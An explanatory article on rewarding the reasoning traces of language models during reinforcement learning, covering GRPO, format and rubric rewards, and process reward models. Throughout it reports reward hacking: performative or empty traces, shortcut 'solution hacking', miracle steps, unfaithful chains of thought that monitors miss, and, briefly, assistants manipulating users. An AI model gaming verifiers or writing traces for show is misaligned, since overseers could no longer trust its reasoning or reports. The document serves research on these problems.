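# Rewarding the Shape of Reasoning and the Risk of Performative Traces

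## What does it mean to reward the shape of reasoning?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. That working is the *trace*, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. GPT-5 Thinking, the example in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), is a reasoning model.

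Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or second model called the *verifier* scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* depends on the trace. For a process reward, the verifier may check whether the working sits between prescribed tags, keeps to one language, includes a step that tests the result, or is correct line by line. Visible features like these are easy to check, but whether the model reasoned well is much harder to observe, and this gap causes most of the problems with process rewards.

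### What a trace is for

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the trace as working memory. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, networks in which information moves from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes each token. A result that forms in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, but a capable model can do a short calculation, such as 7 times 12, without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues point out that models often think out loud anyway, and even on hard tasks the trace may leave out part of the relevant reasoning.

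To apply reinforcement learning to a language model, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats the prompt plus all the tokens written so far as a state, and the next token as an action. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the whole response, where the trace and the answer are both just tokens. A pure outcome reward does not score the trace itself, so training changes the trace only through its contribution to answers that earn reward.

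### How GRPO turns scores into training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way of doing this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then used it to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO follows these steps for each question.

1. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts, each with its own trace and answer. DeepSeekMath used 64 attempts per question and DeepSeek-R1 used 16.
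2. The verifier scores them, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score.
4. It divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
5. It applies that one number to every token of the attempt, trace included.

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

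Suppose a group has four attempts and only one reaches the right answer, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. A clip limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a separately trained network to estimate the reward to expect from an attempt. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

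Step 5 matters most for the trace because it gives every sentence in a successful attempt the same advantage, whether or not the sentence helped solve the problem. The algorithm can separate useful sentences from useless ones only statistically, over many groups, if attempts with the useful sentences succeed more often.

The division in step 4 also gives extra weight to questions on which the attempts barely differ, because dividing by a small standard deviation produces large advantages, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but this weakens the signal from questions that the model almost always fails, where a rare success may be worth learning from.

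### Outcome reward, process reward and their sum

Let $p$ be the problem, $\tau = (\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n)$ the steps of the trace, $a$ the model's answer and $a^\star$ the correct one. The simplest outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}[a = a^\star]$$

A process reward takes the trace as input. It can be a single score for the whole trace, $R_{\text{proc}}(p, \tau)$, or a score for each step in the light of the steps before it, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write as

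$$r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a trained scoring model. DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO for step scores normalises all the step scores in the group together, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Tokens in the same attempt can therefore have different advantages.

In practice developers often add several terms together:

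$$R = w_{\text{out}}\,R_{\text{out}}(p,a) + \sum_k w_k\,R_k(p,\tau)$$

Each $w$ is a weight and each $R_k$ is a process reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1*, was trained with an accuracy reward and an equally weighted *format reward* for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Its developers left out learned scoring models for reasoning tasks because they had found that such models could be exploited in large training runs.

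In GRPO, a process reward can have a large effect even when its weight is small, because each attempt's score is normalized against the others in its group. Suppose all four attempts at a hard problem are wrong, two of them use the tags, and the format reward has a weight of 0.1. The scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A weight of 1 would give the same advantages. Whenever the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, the advantages depend entirely on the process reward, however small its weight. Once every attempt uses the tags, the format reward adds the same constant to each score and no longer affects the advantages.

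### From tags to valid steps

Process rewards differ in how much of the reasoning they take into account, ranging roughly from its form alone to the validity of each step.

| What earns the reward | Example | What a trace can lack and still earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Tags in place, answer in a box, one language throughout, few characters | Any reasoning at all |
| Presence of a step | The text contains a check of the result | A check that could have failed |
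| Compliance with a rubric | A judge marks listed criteria as met | Anything the list omits or the judge misreads |
| Correctness of each step | A scoring model rates every line | Any bearing on how the model reached its answer |

Rewards for form are usually simple formulas. To stop its second model from mixing English and Chinese, DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the reward. This made traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tested a length penalty that subtracted $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ from a coding score for every character of reasoning, or 0.3 points for 12,000 characters. The most extreme case is *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), which used form as a stand-in for correct answers when training models on mathematics.

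Simple rules can also detect whether a reasoning step is present. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote fixed rules that search a security analysis for three steps: identifying a vulnerability, tracing the flow of data and assessing whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The rules label whether each step occurs without checking whether it is correct. Li and colleagues used the labels to study models, but a developer could easily turn the same rules into a reward.

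A *rubric reward* combines many such criteria, each with a weight, and usually relies on another model to judge them. Step correctness is the most demanding target and usually requires a process reward model, a network trained to score steps. Some developers label a step by whether it is valid in itself, and others by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. Liu and colleagues treat this choice as a basic design decision.

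### Two traces with the same score

Take a short problem: Mia buys 7 packs of 12 pens and gives away 15 pens. How many does she have left? One attempt contains this trace:

> 7 packs of 12 pens make 7 × 12 = 84 pens. She gives away 15, so 84 − 15 = 69 remain.

Another contains this one:

> Let me work through this carefully, step by step. First I identify the relevant quantities. Then I combine them in the right order. Let me double-check. Everything is consistent, so the result is 69.

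Both traces have the reasoning between the tags and 69 in the box, so with equal weights for accuracy and format, both score 2. Only the derivation contains any arithmetic. The other trace gives 69 without showing how it was calculated, so the model must have found it internally or guessed it.

The group could also include two more attempts that each score 1. One multiplies correctly but slips in the subtraction and answers 79 in perfect format. The other derives 69 but forgets the tags. The mean score is then 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the derivation and the empty trace each get an advantage of +1, while the two new attempts each get −1, even though both show real working. Training on this group makes the model more likely to write "Let me double-check" and, in the attempts where 7 × 12 = 84 appears alongside a slip, less likely to write that step.

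Moving up the scale helps only if the verifier checks for the right thing. A crude reward for including a checking step would rank the empty trace above the derivation, since only the empty trace mentions a check. A scoring model that flags false statements would find none in either. A rubric would separate them if its author had thought to require the multiplication.

The empty trace is a small case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which is narrower and covers cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. It calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that if a model may adopt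 any policy, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable with respect to each other only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless for training. The theorem concerns what is possible in principle and doesn't establish whether a given training run will find the hack.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, express the difference between what developers want, $r^\star$, and what they measure, $\tilde r$, as a proxy gap:

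$$\Delta(x,y) = r^\star(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$. They attribute the gap to compression: a score is a single number, so many different outputs end up with the same one, and a valid proof may tie with a fabricated argument. Optimisation then drifts towards whichever of the tied outputs is easiest to produce. This is a hypothesis that organises known cases more than a tested law, but it fits the pens well enough. It covers outcome rewards too, since a lucky guess and a sound derivation both earn 1.

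### Correct, legible, faithful, monitorable

People who praise or criticise a trace often have different properties in mind, and a trace can have any one of these without the others. A trace is *correct* if its statements are true and each follows from what came before. It is *legible* if a person can follow it. It is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. It is *monitorable* to the degree that a separate observer can use it to predict a stated property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating on a test.

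Legibility is the easiest to measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade it from 0 to 4, and five reasoning models averaged between 97 and 100 percent of the maximum on hard benchmarks. The rubric explicitly excludes the quality of the reasoning, so a trace that wanders down wrong paths can get full marks if a reader can follow it. Even a flawless derivation gets zero if it is written in a language other than the user's.

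Correctness and faithfulness can conflict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an earlier test in which experimenters planted an error in a model's working. If the model already knows the right answer and gives it despite the error, the user is better served, but the trace is unfaithful because the answer did not come from it. A mismatch can also arise without tampering. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a case where the written derivation computed one value while the model's internal state indicated a different answer, though the method for reading that state is only a proxy. Parekh and Goyal divide faithfulness further into whether the model keeps writing after its answer is already recoverable (which can happen even in a valid proof, if it repeats itself), whether the written premises entail the answer, and whether the visible steps caused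 the internal computation.

Monitorability depends on the reader as much as on the text. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give the example of a faithful trace in French and a monitor that doesn't know French. Li and colleagues found a less obvious failure when they gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer for a set of security problems. The jury matched the human label on 42 percent of one model's analyses, whereas always guessing the most common label would have matched 53 percent. Across three models' analyses, it marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one account of a buffer overflow that could not happen, because the string functions involved all stop at the same character. The samples are small, with fewer than 60 responses per model, and with a stricter rubric the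 jury made the opposite error, accepting almost nothing. Still, many rubric rewards depend on judges of this kind, and these judges made their errors even with the reference answer.

A trace can omit something that influenced the answer even when the model needs the trace to reach that answer. Emmons and colleagues argue, roughly, that a task hard enough to require written reasoning forces the model to reveal that reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the target answer without it. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct responses that met this condition, and the traces almost never mentioned it. They suggest that a model may need the trace for some steps,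 such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another attribute affects the answer in a single internal step.

A process reward is computed from the text of a trace. Legibility can be judged from that text, and so can correctness if the verifier is good enough. Faithfulness can't, because it is a relation between the text and a computation that a reader of the trace cannot see. The pens example suggests that whether rewarding a trace's visible features improves reasoning or only its appearance depends largely on whether the model needs those features to reach the answer. If it cannot reach 69 without writing the multiplication down, attempts that skip it fail more often, and a reward for showing it pushes the same way as a reward for the answer. If it can reach 69 unaided, real working and filler are equally likely to end in the right answer, and the model will learn to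 write whichever passes the verifier with less effort.

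## Why reward the steps as well as the answer?

An outcome reward gives the model one number for a whole attempt. That number doesn't show which step went wrong in a failed attempt, or whether the steps in a successful one were sound. Researchers have argued for process reward for both of these reasons, and also for safety.

### Finding the step that failed

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the result. With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every step the same credit, so if a solution goes wrong at step 19 of 20, training makes the 18 good steps less likely along with the bad one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, calls it the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models and argues that the problem gets worse as attempts grow longer and more complex.

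Rewarding only the answer also makes it harder to learn from hard problems. *InT* (2026) points out that when every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all 16 attempts in a group about 85 percent of the time. Some of those attempts may have been nearly right, and a score for each step would distinguish an attempt with 18 sound steps from one that was wrong from the start.

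Outcome reward can also be used to give finer feedback. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, has the model pick the step where a failed attempt went wrong, write several new continuations from there, and learn from which ones succeed. This method needs no outside judge of the steps, and it consistently beat standard GRPO on reasoning benchmarks.

### Two early comparisons

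The other argument is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

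Researchers at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The version that relied most on outcomes was given five worked examples, then generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right answer, repeating this for several rounds. The version that relied most on process was trained to imitate solutions written by people. Other versions used a reward model trained to predict either whether the final answer was right or whether the steps so far were right. To label the steps, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

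At test time each model generated 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. Annotators then read 200 solutions with correct answers from each of the main versions and looked for wrong steps.

| Training | Method of picking a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
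| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on answer-trained scores | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step-trained scores | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

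The models in the first two rows got nearly the same number of answers right, but the one trained on answers alone made faulty steps much more often. This is good evidence that models with similar accuracy on final answers can differ in how well they reason. It is weaker evidence for process *reward*, because the better model learned by imitating human solutions. In the last two rows, both models learned by reinforcement, and the one rewarded with step-trained scores did no better.

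Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The answer-trained reward model's scores agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77 percent. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer, but warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. The step-error rates are also noisy. The 19.8 percent figure falls to 7.9 percent if both annotators must agree on an error and rises to 31.7 percent if one is enough.

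In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI, using models based on GPT-4 and competition problems from the MATH dataset. Human labellers marked each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. The labellers knew the right answer but saw no reference solution. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current scoring model rated highly, because these were likely to contain mistakes it had missed. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

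From these labels, a process reward model, or step-scorer, learned to estimate the probability that each step is correct. Its score for a solution is the product of those probabilities. A second model, the answer-scorer, learned only to predict whether the final answer was right. A separate model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each scorer picked the one it rated highest. The step-scorer's picks were right on 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems, and its lead over the answer-scorer widened as the number of solutions grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step-scorer got 72.9 percent right, the answer-scorer 63.8 and a majority vote 61.3.

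The two scorers had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the training solutions were identical and the large step-scorer supplied the labels. Step labels again worked better. Whole-solution labels from the large scorer, which can mark a solution wrong for bad working even if its answer is right, also worked better than simple answer checking. Part of the weakness of answer checking therefore comes from lucky solutions, and part from not knowing where a failed solution went wrong. Uesato and colleagues had found a small difference in final answers, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the amount of labelling. Their results suggest that a few step labels work about as well as many answer labels, and that step labels work better when there are many of both.

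This experiment used the scorers only to choose among finished samples. The generator was not trained on either scorer's scores, so it could not adapt to their mistakes as it could in reinforcement learning. Step scores used in training may reward fluent but wrong solutions, according to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This kind of weakness led DeepSeek to avoid learned scorers.

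### Shortcuts on hard problems

How often a right answer comes from bad reasoning depends heavily on the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found such cases to be extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and attributed this to the large number of possible answers, which makes a lucky guess unlikely.

The situation is different with harder material. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies "solution hacking", in which a model gets the right answer but replaces an essential step of the derivation with a guess, a search or a half-remembered result. Asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81 percent metal by mass, one model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fitted. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87 percent) or the nitrate (77 percent), so it had not ruled them out.

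Whether a method counts as a hack depends on what the problem was meant to test. Ren and colleagues describe another case, in which a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated their size from the sixth root of the product and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the match proves the answer correct. Ren and colleagues still count the method as a hack because the search replaced the number theory the problem was supposed to require.

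To measure how common this is, they had 21 experts with doctorates label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry without knowing which model wrote them or the results of an automatic audit. They used 180 of the labels to develop a panel of three language models that votes on whether a solution is hacked, and kept 120 for testing. They gave the panel the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and no model judged its own work. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4 percent of the time.

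The panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 percent of those to competition problems and 37.4 percent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. For the eleven models tested on the two harder groups, Ren and colleagues also calculated how many of the *right* answers came from shortcuts. Results for seven of those models are shown here.

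| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers reached by a shortcut | Right answers without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

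GPT-5.5 has the most right answers, but Kimi-K3 leads once the shortcuts are removed. Small differences between models shouldn't carry much weight. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were on the judging panel, so only two judges voted on their solutions and both had to agree, which tends to lower their rates.

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39 percent of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17 percent of clean solutions. But with those error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only if more than about 30 percent of solutions are hacked, so the rates for several of the stronger models may well not be lower bounds. A separate correction, based on an earlier single judge, did raise the estimates in all three subjects.

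The rate depends on more than difficulty. PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is among the hardest in the study, had the lowest rate at 16 percent. This may be because its answers are symbolic formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

Ren and colleagues also told three of the models to derive their answers properly or abstain. Under the strictest instruction, the hack rate fell from 22.3 to 6.9 percent and correct answers fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent. Correct answers reached without a shortcut fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent, and the models abstained on 22.5 percent of problems. This suggests that the models mostly used shortcuts when they couldn't derive the answer.

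Scoring each step for correctness wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. When Ren and colleagues tried a checker that looks for wrong steps, it flagged about 85 percent of the hacked solutions but also 53 percent of the honest ones, often for small slips. Such a checker can also miss a solution that relies on numerical search, because a search carried out perfectly contains no wrong steps.

### Is outcome reward to blame?

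Ren and colleagues conjecture that models take shortcuts because developers train them with outcome rewards. If only the final answer counts, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and a model earns the same reward whether it derives the answer or finds it by chance. They didn't test this, which would take a controlled training experiment, and their comparison of successive model versions doesn't show whether they are right. Hack rates fell with each new version in the GPT and Gemini lines, but in the Claude Opus line they fell from 50.3 to 20.4 percent between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2 percent in 4.8.

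There is also a theoretical argument that outcome reward should favour good reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, let $p$ be the share of attempts with a sound trace, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an unsound one. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

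$$\bar A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose one trace in five is sound, and that sound traces reach the correct answer with probability $\alpha = 0.9$ and unsound ones with probability $\beta = 0.3$. Sound traces then get an average advantage of about +0.97 and unsound ones about −0.24, so training shifts the model towards sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. Training discourages unsound reasoning only because it leads to wrong answers more often.

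When Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, the share of its correct answers with sound reasoning, as judged by a smaller model, rose slowly from the first steps of training. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

The argument depends on $\alpha$ being larger than $\beta$, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always hold. If a model can recall or guess the answer, $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ and the pressure towards sound reasoning disappears. The rates that Ren and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.7 imply that its hacked solutions were right about 43 percent of the time and its other solutions about 42 percent. This suggests that an outcome reward may do little to favour derivations over shortcuts on hard problems, although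 the comparison isn't exactly the one in the theorem, because an honest attempt can contain mistakes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, also found that outcome reward doesn't reliably make a model's answer depend on its trace.

### Training away miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, provide some of the best evidence that judging the process can help. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with an outcome reward, then looked at solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and sorted them into six types. One type is the *miracle step*, where the right result suddenly appears after confused or invalid working. On one problem about an unknown pair of functions, the model tried two pairs that failed,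 then wrote the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for a single value and declared it the only solution.

To see where these results came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83 percent of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of problems with other kinds of faulty solutions. The researchers suspect the model had memorised some answers before this training began, but note that the evidence is only correlational.

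They then replaced the outcome reward with a rubric reward. For each problem, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a list of criteria, such as showing how each step leads to the next and checking the conditions a method requires. A small scoring model, trained to match Gemini's marks, gave each solution a score from 0 to 10. The rest of the training setup stayed the same.

AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition problems. The share of these problems with at least one attempt out of 1,024 that was both correct and judged sound rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 across the evaluation, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer and more detailed derivations.

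Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks and judged the final solutions, so it might have favoured the rubric-trained model. A human check found that its judgements were mostly accurate and did not favour that model. Mang and colleagues concede that it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's knowledge of mathematics. The rubric-trained model might also have learned to write convincing derivations around answers it already knew, but that can't easily explain the whole result, since it also solved more problems when only the final answer counted.

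*PRIME* (2026) reports a smaller gain from combining the two kinds of reward. Adding a reasoning check to an outcome reward raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 41.7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 47.1 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one.

### The safety argument

The early safety case for supervising process was mainly about the flaws of outcome measures, not mathematics scores. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that any measure of outcomes is an imperfect proxy, and that a sufficiently capable system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. They add that for tasks such as long-range forecasting or policy advice, outcome data arrive far too late to train on. They propose breaking a task into steps that people understand and supervising each step directly. Engineers could not learn from repeated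 launches of the James Webb Space Telescope, but they similarly expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

Lightman and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They argue that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. Safety measures often reduce performance, but in their experiment process supervision also performed better, a result they call a "negative alignment tax".

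This version of the argument holds only if the trace is the model's real reasoning. If the model settles its answer internally and writes the trace for the scorer, a good trace is weak evidence of how the model decides. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that a written trace doesn't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations. Ought partly anticipated this problem, since its proposal limits the hidden computation between readable steps. Steven Byrnes objects more bluntly in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay last updated in 2025, that each printed step is itself the outcome of a black-box process, so calling the method process-based is "almost a shell game".

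Another part of the safety argument holds even if the trace isn't truthful. Uesato and colleagues imagine that an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, later changes in their preferences don't affect the reward for that action, so training doesn't encourage the manipulation.

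Byrnes finds the same idea in Holden Karnofsky's proposed version of process supervision. The system thinks in isolation and proposes a step, an auditor sometimes rates the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal. Even if the system thought for an hour in a way nobody could read, training would never reward it for the real-world effects of its actions. Byrnes accepts that this would stop training from gradually reinforcing unnoticed power-seeking. But it wouldn't stop a system from learning to make its proposals look better than they are, and he doubts that a system this restricted could do much of importance.

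That protection depends on leaving outcomes out of the reward altogether. Developers often add a score for the trace to a score for the result, which removes the protection because the result still affects the reward for everything the model wrote before it.

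## What does a model learn from a reward for format?

The simplest process reward to add to an outcome reward is one for format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the usual example. Its prompt asks for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. A program checks the answer, either by comparing a boxed result with the known answer or by running code against test cases. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers limited their constraints to this structure so that they could watch the reasoning develop without steering it towards particular content.

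The reasoning changed a great deal anyway. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and the model used words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as it had at the start. The format reward gives no credit for these words, so they probably spread because attempts containing them reached the right answer more often.

To test their reward for keeping to a single language, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained without the reward mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores.

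The developers avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because of the risk of exploitation, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. They did use learned models to score general helpfulness, and there the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at Codeforces programming problems, which was the kind of exploitation they had feared. They therefore confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. A rule that checks for tags doesn't have this weakness, since the tags are either there or not, but it doesn't assess the text between them.

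### What the bonus teaches on hard problems

When every attempt at a hard problem fails, GRPO's normalisation makes a format bonus of 0.2 count as much as a reward of 1 for a right answer. If two of four failed attempts use the format tags, the advantages are the same as if those two had been right and there were no format reward.

The wrong derivations in the two tagged attempts then become more likely, and a nearly correct derivation that lacks a tag becomes less likely. If tagged and untagged attempts are otherwise alike, these effects cancel out over many groups and the model learns only to use the tags. If they differ in other ways, it learns those differences too. For example, an attempt that hits the length limit never closes its tags, so the bonus can favour short attempts on problems that need long ones.

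Developers can change the rule in several ways. The table gives the advantages for two groups of four attempts. In group A, all four attempts are wrong and two have tags. In group B, one attempt is right but untagged, one is wrong but tagged, and the other two are wrong and untagged.

| Rule | A: tagged / untagged | B: right, untagged | B: wrong, tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the answer, 0.2 for format | +1 / −1 | +1.70 | −0.24 |
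| 1 for each | +1 / −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 0.2, but nothing at all without tags | +1 / −1 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 and 0.2, but format pays only if the answer is right | 0 / 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 and 0.2, without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.1 / −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

Lowering the weight of the format reward helps only in group B, which has a right answer without tags and a wrong answer with them. When format and accuracy have equal weights, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, training reinforces both answers equally.

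*Gating* makes one reward conditional on another. If the answer counts only when the format is right, group A is unchanged, but group B gets worse because training discourages its only right answer and strongly encourages a wrong one. The opposite gate, which rewards format only when the answer is right, removes this problem, but a model that rarely answers correctly then gets almost no help learning the format.

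Not dividing by the standard deviation keeps the format bonus in proportion to the reward for a right answer. Two right answers in a group of four would then each have an advantage of +0.5, five times that of each tagged failure in group A. But rare successes also get less weight. One right answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +0.94 instead of +3.87.

These effects end once every attempt includes the tags, because all attempts then earn the same bonus. The damage a format reward does therefore depends on how quickly the model learns the format and what else it learns before then.

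### Training on form alone

Experiments that reward format without checking whether the answer is correct show more directly what a format reward does. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem. They compared three rewards, including one for correct answers and one for any boxed answer that a program could parse as mathematics. Under the second, "3/2" passed whether or not it was correct, while an empty box or an unclosed bracket failed.

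The last reward added a score for length to the format score. With $x$ as the response's share of the maximum length, the added score was

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1-(1-2x)^2 & x \le 0.5 \\ 1-2(2x-1)^2 & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The length score peaks at half the maximum length and drops to −1 at the limit. A response in the wrong format cannot earn a positive length score.

After training on about 17,000 problems, the models had these accuracies:

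| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 16.7% | 50.8% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Right answers | 26.7% | 74.6% | 57.8% | 53.0% |
| Format | 26.7% | 72.6% | 55.4% | 51.6% |
| Format and length | 33.3% | 76.8% | 60.2% | 56.8% |

The format reward did as well as the reward for right answers for the first 15 steps, which account for more than 85 percent of the total improvement, but then it stalled. The version that also included a length reward kept improving and finished ahead, although its lead on AIME was only two problems out of 30. When Xin and colleagues trained on a smaller set of problems, the format-and-length model again had the higher average, but only because of AIME. On MATH-500 it tied with the model trained on right answers, and on AMC it was behind.

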